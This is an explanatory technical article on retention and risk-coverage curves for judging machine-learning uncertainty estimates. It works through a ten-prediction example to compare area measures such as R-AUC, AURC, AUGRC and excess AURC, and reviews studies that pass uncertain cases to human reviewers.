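# Retention curves for evaluating uncertainty estimates, on familiar and on shifted data

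## What is a retention curve, and how is one drawn?

A retention curve is a graph that shows whether a model's uncertainty estimates identify its mistakes. Many machine learning models can give each output a number indicating how uncertain it is. To draw the curve, an evaluator ranks the outputs by this number, removes the most uncertain ones a few at a time, and plots the total error that remains. If the numbers are informative, the error falls quickly, because most of the outputs removed early are mistakes. If they are uninformative, the error falls only in proportion to the number of outputs removed.

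A prediction is the model's output for one case, such as a label, an exam grade or a translated sentence. Its error measures how far it is from the correct answer. For a classifier, the error is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while for a temperature forecast it might be the squared difference in degrees. Each prediction also has an uncertainty score, a number that is higher for less certain predictions. For a classifier, this can simply be one minus the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. Another common source is an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting points. The more their predictions differ, the higher the score.

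The evaluator needs test cases with known answers, which can be in-domain or shifted. In-domain data resemble the model's training data, and shifted data come from different conditions. In *Shifts*, a benchmark built from industrial data, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained weather models on data from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September 2018 and early April 2019. Their shifted evaluation data came from snowy and polar climates from May to July 2019. Models tend to make more and larger errors under such conditions, so a useful uncertainty score should rise there too. The evaluator draws the curve the same way for both kinds of data.

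A retention curve models a practical arrangement in which a system passes its doubtful cases to a person. In *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment*, Malinin, Ragni and colleagues (2017) studied automatic graders for a spoken English exam. No training set covers every accent and type of mistake, so candidates whom the software could not grade reliably would go to human examiners. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, a primer from the Oxford machine learning group OATML, gives two other examples: a self-driving car that returns control to its passenger, and a diagnostic model that refers a patient to a specialist. The curve's horizontal axis shows the retention fraction, which is the share of cases on which the system uses the model's own prediction, starting with the most certain. At a retention fraction of 0.8, the model keeps the most certain 80% of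 cases and a person takes the other 20%.

### Drawing the curve

The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on every test case and record each prediction with its uncertainty score.
2. Compare each prediction with the correct answer and record its error.
3. Sort the cases by uncertainty score, lowest first.
4. Pick a retention fraction, keep that share of the predictions from the most certain end, and hand over the rest.
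5. Add up the errors of the retained predictions and divide by the size of the whole test set.
6. Repeat for every fraction from 0 to 1 and plot the results.

Step 5 gives the error-retention curve. It counts every case handed over as correct, on the assumption that the person supplies the right answer; other curves divide by the number of retained cases instead. For a test set of $n$ cases, with $e_{(i)}$ the error of the $i$-th most certain prediction, the height of the curve when the model keeps $k$ of them is

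$$E(k/n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

Each point on the curve differs from the one before it by a single term, so the sum need not be recomputed at every fraction. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) includes the same observation about a closely related curve. Recomputing the sum each time takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2$, while sorting once and keeping a running total takes a number proportional to $n \ln n$.

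In this example, a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least certain, and the 3rd, 8th and 10th are wrong. The table shows the error-retention curve for this ranking and two reference lines.

| Position | Prediction | Retention fraction | Error-retention curve | Random ranking | Ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
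| 3 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 9 | right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

From left to right, the curve stays flat wherever the next prediction is right and climbs by 0.1 wherever it is wrong. From right to left, it shows how the error changes as a person takes over cases, starting with the most doubtful. At the right-hand edge, the model handles all ten cases and its error is 0.3. Handing over the most doubtful case removes a mistake and lowers the error to 0.2. The second handover leaves the error unchanged because the prediction at position 9 was right, and the third lowers it to 0.1. The error then stays at 0.1 until the person has taken eight of the ten cases,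 because the model made its remaining mistake, at position 3, with high confidence.

A real system accepts a case when its uncertainty score is at or below some threshold, so it must accept or reject tied cases together. Malinin and colleagues write the acceptance rule this way in *Shifts*, and the definition that Zhou and colleagues use also brings tied cases in together. If the predictions at positions 7 and 8 have the same score, the curve has points at 0.6 and 0.8 but none between them. A program that simply sorts the list will still report a value at 0.7, which will be 0.1 or 0.2 depending on which of the two cases came first in the file. Averaging over both orders gives 0.15, which lies on the straight line between the neighbouring points. With a coarse score, such as a count of votes among five models, large groups of cases can tie, and the order of the file can then visibly change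 the curve.

Rounding is a similar but smaller matter. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, rounds the number of rejected cases down, so rejecting 25% of ten cases removes two. The effect of rounding would be negligible on a test set of thousands.

### The random and ideal rankings

A retention curve is hard to judge on its own, because the error falls as a person takes over more cases, even if the uncertainty score is useless. Evaluators therefore add two reference lines.

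The random line is the expected curve for scores that carry no information. If the model keeps a random 40% of its predictions, it keeps on average 40% of its errors, so the line runs straight from zero to the model's overall error. A single shuffle of ten cases would give a staircase that moves above and below this line. A model that gives every case the same score also gets the random line, because its curve has only two points, one at each end, joined by a straight line.

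The ideal line comes from removing cases in order of their actual error, largest first, so only someone who already has the answers can draw it. In the example, it stays at zero until the model keeps more than seven cases, then climbs to 0.3 as the model keeps the remaining three. When each prediction is either right or wrong, many rankings produce this line, because the order within the seven right answers and within the three wrong ones doesn't matter.

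All three lines meet at both ends, so the scores affect the curve only between those points. In the ten-prediction example, the curve is below the random line over most of its length, but at a retention fraction of 0.3 it is slightly above, at 0.1 compared with 0.09. A single confident mistake can cause this in a small test set. In *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues describe the random and optimal rankings as bounds on performance, but only the optimal ranking is a bound. A score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones gives a curve above the random line, a case that Malinin (2019) calls "perverse" in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*.

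The ideal line also has a weakness when errors vary in size. Expected squared error combines error that a better model could remove with error from noise in the correct answers themselves, such as differences between examiners' grades. Malinin points out that only the noise remains for a very accurate model. If the noise is equally strong for every case, no uncertainty score could predict which cases will have large errors. An evaluator can still sort the errors afterwards to draw an ideal line, and the model will look poor beside it. A large gap between the model's curve and the ideal line is therefore weaker evidence against an uncertainty score in regression, where predictions are quantities, than in classification tasks with clear right answers.

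A model can lower its curve by making fewer mistakes or by giving its mistakes higher uncertainty scores. In the example, a better model might get the case at position 3 right, which would lower the right-hand end to 0.2. Alternatively, the model could make the same three mistakes but give the one at position 3 a higher score, moving it to position 9. The cases in between would each move up one place, leaving the mistakes at positions 7, 9 and 10. The right-hand end would stay at 0.3, and the curve would match the ideal line at every fraction in the table except 0.7, where it would be 0.1 instead of 0. OATML presents this sensitivity to both changes as the method's attraction, since a deployed system benefits from both. It also means that a lower curve does not by itself show a better uncertainty score.

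### Ranking and calibration

A retention curve depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so doubling every score, squaring them (if they are positive) or replacing them with their ranks leaves the curve unchanged. An evaluator can therefore compare a probability with a variance or a measure of disagreement without converting one into another. But for the same reason, a retention curve does not test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives predictions a 20% chance of being wrong, about one in five of them is wrong.

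Suppose the scores in the ten-prediction example are stated probabilities of error and, from most to least certain, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65. They add up to 3, so the expected number of mistakes is three, which matches the actual number. The counts also match reasonably well within each half of the list, with 0.75 mistakes expected and one made among the first five predictions, and 2.25 expected and two made among the last five. These results are consistent with good calibration, but ten cases are too few to establish it.

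If every score is divided by ten, the scores add up to 0.3 expected mistakes. The model still makes three, so the scores understate its error rate by a factor of ten. The order of the cases stays the same, and so does the retention curve. The change still matters to anyone who runs the system, because a rule that sends every case with an estimated chance of error above 40% to a person would send three cases under the original scores and none under the new ones.

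Real models can also be well calibrated but poor at ranking their predictions by uncertainty. Malinin tested several automatic graders on 224 candidates for the spoken English exam, using rejection curves to measure ranking. To check calibration, he used each model's stated variance to calculate an interval that should contain a given share of the true grades, then counted how many it did contain. Density networks, which output a predicted grade and a variance, were the best calibrated. Yet they scored only 10.1 for ranking, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 100 is ideal, and that score varied by about 7 points either way between training runs. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method whose variance grows with distance from the training data, scored 22.8, although its intervals were too wide. The test set was small and all the ranking scores were low, so the exact figures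 should be treated with caution, but a user who chose a grader by calibration alone would have picked one of the weaker models for deciding which candidates to refer.

Some other measures, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes), mix the two properties. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to using the Brier score to judge systems that reject cases, because its calibration component dilutes the focus on ranking. It also works only for scores that come directly from a classifier's output probabilities.

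### History and names

The idea that a classifier should withhold a label when no class is probable enough goes back to Chow, who proposed it in 1957. In 1970 he showed that the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises, and he derived the best possible trade-off between the two. His result assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but real models only estimate them, so their rejections need testing.

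In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) used the trade-off to choose between classifiers. They worked on gene-expression data, where a doctor might prefer no diagnosis to an unreliable one, and plotted accuracy against the rejection rate from 0 to 100%. Curves for different classifiers often crossed. In one simulation with 50 training examples and 10,000 test cases, a support vector machine was right about 87% of the time without rejection and a random forest about 85%, but the random forest was more accurate when half of the cases were rejected. They concluded that a laboratory that intends to use rejection can choose the wrong classifier if it compares them without rejection.

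Much of the subject's present vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They called the practice selective classification, and defined coverage as the share of cases the classifier accepts and risk as its average loss on those cases. They studied theoretically which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method could guarantee. Their diagram puts risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, the reverse of the usual arrangement today.

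The version in which a person's answers replace the rejected predictions comes from the work on spoken English. In their 2017 paper, Malinin and colleagues plotted the correlation between the combined grades and those of expert examiners, so their curves rise towards 1 as a person grades more of the candidates. Two of their density networks each had a correlation of 0.871 with the experts when they graded every candidate. When a person graded the 10% of candidates each network was most uncertain about, the correlation rose to 0.887 for one network and 0.902 for the other, which had been trained to report high variance on artificial unfamiliar inputs. The 2019 thesis put error on the vertical axis instead, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) extended the method to machine translation and speech recognition. *Shifts* then used error-retention curves to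 compare models on in-domain and shifted cases together.

Most of the names for the horizontal axis are interchangeable. Retention fraction and coverage are the same quantity, and the rejection rate is one minus either, so a retention fraction of 0.8 is a coverage of 0.8 and a rejection rate of 0.2. A plot against rejection rate is simply the mirror image of a plot against coverage. The vertical axis is a more frequent source of confusion. Traub and colleagues match error-retention curves with what they call generalized risk-coverage curves, and accuracy-rejection curves with ordinary risk-coverage curves. The phrase "rejection curve" alone does not settle which kind a paper has drawn. In Malinin's thesis it means that a human answer replaces each rejected prediction. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022), a review of medical image analysis, describes the same sorting procedure but computes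 performance on the remaining predictions only, as does *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*

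## What happens to the rejected cases, and what does the area then mean?

Many papers measure error only on the predictions the model keeps, instead of counting rejected cases as correct. This choice changes the shape of the curve and the meaning of the area under it, and it can reverse the ranking of two uncertainty scores.

### Two averages

Suppose a hospital accepts a model's readings of 300 scans out of 1,000 and has doctors read the other 700. Of the 300 accepted readings, 30 are wrong. A manager who wants to know how often the model's mistakes get through across all scans would divide 30 by 1,000 and get 3%. A patient whose scan was among the 300 would want the error rate for accepted readings, which is 30 divided by 300, or 10%.

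The error-retention curve uses the manager's average, and the risk-coverage curve uses the patient's. When the model keeps $k$ of $n$ predictions, the height of the risk-coverage curve is

$$R(k/n) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

$R$ differs from the error-retention curve $E$ only in dividing the sum by $k$ instead of $n$, so multiplying $R$ by the retention fraction gives $E$. When each prediction is either right or wrong, $E$ is the share of all cases that are retained and wrong, while $R$, usually called the selective risk, is the share of retained cases that are wrong.

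R-AUC is the area under the error-retention curve, and AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better for both. Traub and colleagues call $E$ the generalized risk and the area under its curve AUGRC, so AUGRC and R-AUC are the same number for right-or-wrong errors. In the ten-prediction example, where the 3rd, 8th and 10th predictions are wrong, R-AUC is 0.105 by the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. AURC is 0.187, the mean of the ten selective risks.

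### How much each mistake counts

Each area is a weighted sum of the model's mistakes, and the two differ only in the weights. A mistake at position $i$ belongs to the retained set whenever the model keeps $i$ or more predictions. Each time, it adds $1/n$ to the error-retention curve. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the resulting weight under the trapezoid rule, which in the numbering used here is

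$$\frac{n - i + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n^2}.$$

On the risk-coverage curve, the same mistake adds $1/k$ when the model keeps $k$ predictions, so its weight in AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For ten predictions, the weights at six of the positions are:

| Position of the mistake | Added to R-AUC | Added to AURC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.193 |
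| 3 | 0.075 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The R-AUC weight falls by the same amount at every step, while the AURC weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. If the mistake at position 3 moves to position 1, R-AUC rises from 0.105 to 0.125, but AURC rises from 0.187 to 0.337. The AURC increase comes entirely from the two smallest retained sets. The selective risk rises from 0 to 100% with one prediction retained, and from 0 to 50% with two. The curve does not change from three predictions onwards.

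Four rankings of seven right predictions and three wrong ones show how much the two areas can differ. Failure AUROC, in the second column, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Positions of the mistakes | Failure AUROC | R-AUC (AUGRC) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 10 | 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| 2, 9, 10 | 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.224 |
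| 1, 8, 10 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.337 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.183 |

The ranking with mistakes at positions 2, 9 and 10 is better by R-AUC than the one with mistakes at 5, 6 and 8, but worse by AURC. The better choice for a user depends on how many cases the model will handle. If the model keeps eight of the ten, it makes one mistake with the first ranking and three with the second. If it keeps four, it makes one with the first and none with the second.

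Different programs can also compute different areas from the same ranking. Some add up the curve's heights at the right-hand end of each step instead of using trapezoids, which gives 0.12 instead of 0.105 in the example. The difference is the model's error rate divided by $2n$, so it is the same for two rankings of the same predictions but varies between models with different error rates. Kuboyama warns that this can change a comparison. In their appendix, Traub and colleagues give the weight for this step version with the numerator $n-i-1$, which would be negative at the last position; it should be $n-i+1$.

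AURC is computed in different ways too. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes the mean of the $n$ selective risks and averages over random orders where scores tie. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the trapezoid rule between retention fractions of $1/n$ and 1, then divides by the width of that range. On the ten predictions, the trapezoid rule gives 0.191 and the mean gives 0.187. When the most certain prediction is wrong, they give 0.302 and 0.337. The differences shrink on large test sets, but areas from different papers are only comparable if the papers computed them in the same way.

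### AUGRC and failure AUROC

Because AUGRC's weights are evenly spaced, it has a simple relationship to accuracy and failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues derive this relationship with integrals, but it can also be derived by counting.

Let $W$ be the number of wrong predictions and $C$ the number of right ones, and let $M$ be the number of misordered pairs, in which a wrong prediction ranks as more certain than a right one. A mistake at position $i$ has $n-i$ cases below it in the ranking, and its weight is that number plus a half, divided by $n^2$. Adding up the cases below every mistake counts two things:

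- right answers below a mistake, which number $M$ in total;
- other mistakes below a mistake, which number $W(W-1)/2$, since each pair of mistakes counts once.

The halves add another $W/2$, so the total is $M + W^2/2$. Dividing by $n^2$, and writing acc for the accuracy $C/n$, gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{M}{n^2} + \frac{W^2}{2n^2} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2,$$

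because $1-\text{AUROC}$ is the share of the $C \times W$ right-wrong pairs that are misordered. In the example, the mistake at position 3 ranks above five right answers and the one at position 8 ranks above one, so $M$ is 6. The failure AUROC is $1 - 6/21$, or 0.714. The first term is then 0.06, the second is 0.045, and they add up to 0.105.

AUGRC is therefore the probability that, when two cases are drawn at random from the test set, the first is wrong and ranks as more certain than the second. A wrong case drawn twice counts as a half. Traub and colleagues instead describe AUGRC as the chance that both cases are wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks as more certain than the right one. If the order of the two cases is ignored, that chance is 0.21 in the example, twice the AUGRC.

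For an ideal ranking, the formula's first term is zero, which leaves an AUGRC of 0.045. For a useless score, with a failure AUROC of 0.5, AUGRC is half the error rate, or 0.15. AUGRC can never exceed 0.5. It falls when accuracy rises at a fixed AUROC, and when AUROC rises at a fixed accuracy.

If two uncertainty scores come from the same model, the accuracy is fixed and AUGRC adds no information beyond failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, makes this point when comparing a model's raw score with the margin between its top two candidates. The formula matched the measured areas to within 0.00001, so the paper reports AUROC and draws no further conclusion from AUGRC. It also illustrates the limits of any area. In one test, which matched medical terms to database entries, the margin had the better area, but the raw score was 8.2 percentage points ahead at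 the chosen operating point of 10%. That difference was inconclusive.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC because they consider AURC unsuitable for comparing methods across all thresholds. They set five requirements for such a measure:

1. It should reflect both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed.
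3. Its view of ranking quality should depend on how many swaps separate the ranking from the ideal one, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any uncertainty score.
5. It should work with any measure of error, including those used for unbalanced classes or image segmentation.

In their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements, failure AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy, and only AUGRC meets all five.

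The objection to AURC under the second requirement depends on accepting the third. AURC falls whenever a mistake moves down past a right answer or a wrong prediction becomes right. It can appear to move the wrong way only if we define ranking quality by failure AUROC, as in the table above, where the ranking 5, 6, 8 has a worse AUROC than 2, 9, 10 but a better AURC. Someone who thinks a mistake at the top of the ranking is much worse than one in the middle would reject the third requirement, and would then have no reason to call AURC's behaviour an error.

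Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice by comparing 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set (random samples of the same size, drawn with replacement) and ranked the scores by their average position across the samples. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Both rankings were stable across the samples, so chance in the test data does not explain the difference.

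The effect looks smaller in their other results. In the main comparison, they chose the training settings for some methods separately for each measure. They also give rankings on the original test sets with the settings held fixed. In those rankings, the same three methods lead on four datasets, with changes only on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The leading scores are also close together. On SVHN, the six best AUGRC values lie between 0.00338 and 0.00344.

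Traub and colleagues' clearest case comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared two scores. One comes from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain. The other is the entropy, or spread, of class probabilities averaged over many runs with parts of the network switched off at random. The DeepGamblers model had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but a worse AURC. It made 446 mistakes, but four confident ones caused the peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to a retention fraction of about 0.27. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident mistakes of both models were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

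Mislabelled images are a particular problem for AURC because a good model's most confident "mistakes" are often correct predictions with wrong labels. By the formulas above, a wrong label on the top-ranked of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images adds about 0.00098 to AURC and 0.0001 to AUGRC. The AUGRC of the DeepGamblers score averaged 0.0044 over five training runs, so one such label would account for roughly 2% of it. For AURC, the share can be ten times as large. It is worth checking the labels of the most confident mistakes before comparing models by AURC, and this takes little time because there are so few.

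### The case for AURC

AURC became popular partly because failure AUROC can be badly misleading. Ding, Liu and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019). They trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10, then deliberately made it worse by changing its most uncertain correct answers to wrong ones.

| Right answers made wrong | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
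|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

The damaged models are no better at any threshold, but their failure AUROC rises, because the added mistakes all have high uncertainty and are easy to detect. AURC correctly gets worse, and AUGRC would too, since a new mistake at a fixed position always adds a positive weight. The experiment is a strong argument against using failure AUROC to compare different models, but not a reason to choose AURC over AUGRC.

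Ding and colleagues also proved that, when two models have equal accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their ROC curves, the graphs from which AUROC comes. Both graphs use the same two counts, the right answers retained and the wrong answers retained, as the threshold moves. Even when accuracies differ, the model with the lower selective risk at any retention fraction also has the lower generalized risk, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by that fraction. A model whose curve is lower throughout therefore has both the lower AURC and the lower AUGRC. The two areas can rank models differently only when the curves cross, and then a plot is more useful than either area.

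The main argument for AURC is that selective risk is the risk faced by the recipient of an accepted prediction. In the hospital example, 10% is the figure that matters to a patient whose scan the model has read. Traub and colleagues agree for a system with a fixed threshold. They object only to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, arguing that before the threshold is set, nobody knows which cases the model will accept.

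The main difference between AURC and AUGRC is how they weight retention fractions when averaging selective risk. AURC weights them equally, so the risk when the model accepts 1% of cases counts as much as the risk when it accepts all of them, although a hundredth as many people are affected. AUGRC weights each fraction by the number of cases accepted, and equals half the resulting average. Doubling the AUGRC of 0.105 therefore gives 0.21, the chance of error for an accepted case drawn at random across all retention fractions. Since both measures average selective risk, concern for the recipient is not enough reason to prefer AURC. Equal weighting makes more sense if the system might run at a very low retention fraction, although the selective risk at that fraction would then be more informative than any area.

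Researchers have not settled on one measure since 2024. Kuboyama's study uses AUGRC, while *ShiftGuard* and the Pap smear study use AURC. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use a version of AURC that subtracts the area of the ideal ranking. They are especially concerned with confident errors that no analyst reviews, so the heavy weight AURC gives to the top of the ranking is arguably an advantage for them. According to its documentation page, *Evaluating Models*, the software library TorchUncertainty computes both AURC and AUGRC by default for classifiers, along with the selective risk at 80% coverage and the largest coverage that keeps selective risk below 5%.

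Researchers who study AURC have also criticized its weights. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) describe the weights on confident cases as extremely large, even though the order of those cases usually means little. They were designing a training objective, not an evaluation measure, and addressed the problem by holding the weight constant above a chosen confidence level.

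Neither area distinguishes a minor mistake from a serious one if every mistake counts as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves while one places its serious mistakes much higher in the ranking, because swapping a minor mistake with a serious one leaves the curve unchanged. The proof covers any summary that depends only on this curve, including AUGRC. The paper also shows that one system can have the better AURC while the other does better on a measure that accounts for severity. With either kind of curve, an evaluator can avoid the problem by weighting each error by its actual severity before summing.

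### Small test sets

An area computed from a test set is only an estimate of the area for all the cases the model might meet. Zhou and colleagues studied how good this estimate is for AURC. They first showed that the true AURC is an ordinary average error in which each case has the weight

$$-\ln(1-G),$$

where $G$ is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1. A case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the boundary of the most confident 1% has 4.6, and one at the boundary of the most confident 0.1% has 6.9. There is no upper limit. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is simply $G$, which averages one half, so no mistake can count for more than twice the average.

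In a finite test set, each case's weight has to be estimated from its position in the ranking. The usual estimate of AURC does this through the sums of fractions given earlier. Zhou and colleagues show that this estimate is generally biased, though the bias shrinks as the test set grows. The weights are least certain for the most confident cases. By their formula, the mean squared error of a weight in the middle of the ranking is about $1/n$ for $n$ cases, or 0.001 for a thousand, but for the most confident case it stays near 1.6 however large the test set becomes. The AURC estimate still converges, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, a slightly weaker guarantee than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a plain average.

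They tested this by splitting large test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's AURC with the value for the whole set. The estimates got closer to the full-set value as the batches grew, for both photographs and Amazon product reviews. Another approximation, SELE, designed as a lower bound on AURC, did not reliably improve with more data.

The weighted form also makes AURC usable as a training objective. One small image classifier had an AURC of 0.0447 on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on this objective, compared with 0.0497 after fine-tuning on the standard one.

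Comparing models by AUGRC needs more labelled cases than comparing them by accuracy. If two models give the same answer, its label can't affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because one model may have ranked that answer much higher than the other did. Kuboyama calculated how many labels are needed to determine which model wins on a given test set, whatever the remaining labels turn out to be. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the labels of cases on which the models disagreed were enough to settle every choice by accuracy but none by AUGRC. For AUGRC, the smallest sufficient set of labels averaged 56–57% of the test set.

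Across ten test conditions for pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact winner took 68% to 91% of the 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to 50–67%. These percentages apply when the evaluator must be certain of the winner on one particular test set, so an evaluator who needs only a probable winner could use fewer labels. They are still a reason not to label only the cases on which models disagree, although that is a sensible way to save labels when accuracy is the only concern.

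### When the person can be wrong

R-AUC can be interpreted as the average error of a combined system if whoever takes over the rejected cases always gives the right answer. It can also be interpreted as the average rate at which the model's mistakes go undetected, which requires no assumption about what happens to those cases.

In the ten-prediction example, suppose the person is wrong on a quarter of cases, chosen at random. The model alone has an error of 0.30, and the person alone has an error of 0.25. If the model keeps its seven most certain predictions and the person takes the other three, the expected error is 0.1 from the model plus 0.075 from the person, or 0.175. Handing over more cases raises the error, which reaches 0.275 when the model keeps only three. The ordinary error-retention curve does not show this increase, because it never rises as the person takes over more cases and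 always reaches zero at the left-hand edge.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured the combined error of a model and real doctors in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Their data covered 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors assessed the ultrasound images, giving about 14 opinions per patient, and the correct diagnosis came from tissue examination. The joint curve adds the doctors' errors on rejected cases to the model's errors on retained ones. The error-retention curve is the special case in which the doctors make no errors.

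The model and doctors together did better than either alone, but beyond a certain share of referrals, sending more patients to doctors made the results worse. The best split varied with the method of estimating uncertainty. On data like the training data, one method did best when the model handled 60% of patients, and another when it handled 95%. On scans from ultrasound machines absent from the training data, the combined system's F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, was about 4% higher than the model's or the doctors' alone, and the system used 75% less of the doctors' time. These best results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported each model with whichever uncertainty measure gave the lowest joint error, and the main test set had only 278 patients.

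The best uncertainty score can stay the same even if the person who handles the rejected cases makes mistakes. If the person's error rate is the same for every case, it adds half that rate to the area under the joint curve whatever the ranking, so two scores keep their order, whether they come from the same model or different ones. But Konuk and colleagues found that doctors also made more mistakes on the patients the model was uncertain about, and in that situation the order can change. A case that both the model and the doctor would get wrong adds $1/n$ to the joint area wherever it ranks, because one of them will make the mistake at every retention fraction, but R-AUC still improves when a score moves that case towards the uncertain end. The best ranking for a joint system orders cases by how much more likely the model is to be wrong than the person. Testing a score against that ranking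 requires records of people's answers to the same cases.

Konuk and colleagues recommend measuring the area only over the retention fractions that a hospital might use, for example from 0.5 to 1. Measured this way, with F1 instead of error, their seven methods were almost equal on data like the training data, with areas between 0.388 and 0.394 out of a possible 0.5. The same methods had AURC values from 0.067 to 0.085, a much wider relative spread.

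## How can the quality of the ranking be separated from the model's accuracy?

R-AUC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking, so very different models can have the same area. The three models in this table have the same area, as calculated with the formula that relates AUGRC to accuracy and failure AUROC.

| Error rate | Failure AUROC | R-AUC | Area for a random ranking | Area for an ideal ranking |
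|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.813 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 0.976 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.045 |

The model with the 10% error rate has useless uncertainty scores. The model with the 30% error rate gives almost all of its mistakes higher uncertainty scores than almost all of its right answers. A user who cannot reject any cases should choose the 10% model, but a developer who wants to borrow a method of estimating uncertainty should look at the 30% model.

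The last two columns show how to distinguish the models. When rejected cases count as correct, the area under the random line is $e/2$, where $e$ is the error rate. The region under the ideal line is a triangle with base $e$ and height $e$, so its area is $e^2/2$. The worst ranking gives the mistakes the highest confidence and has an area of $e - e^2/2$, which is as far above the random area as the ideal is below it. Researchers have used these areas by subtracting the ideal area and by dividing by the difference between the random and ideal areas.

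### Subtracting the ideal area

Geifman and colleagues introduced excess AURC in 2018. As Traub and colleagues describe it, the measure is the AURC of the model's ranking minus the AURC of an ideal ranking of the same predictions, written AURC*:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*$$

In the ten-prediction example, with mistakes at positions 3, 8 and 10, the ideal AURC is 0.065 and the excess is 0.187 − 0.065, or 0.122. Even an ideal ranking has some area under its curve, which comes from the classifier's mistakes and not from the uncertainty score. Subtracting that area is meant to leave only the part caused by poor ranking.

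The subtraction does not achieve this. According to Traub and colleagues, Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva both showed in 2023 that excess AURC still varies with accuracy. A useless uncertainty score makes this easy to see. Its AURC is simply the error rate $e$. On a large test set, the ideal AURC is $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$, so the excess for a useless score is

$$-(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

The excess AURC is 0.049 at an error rate of 5%, 0.095 at 10% and 0.250 at 30%. It is five times as high for the least accurate model as for the most accurate one, although the score is equally useless in all three cases.

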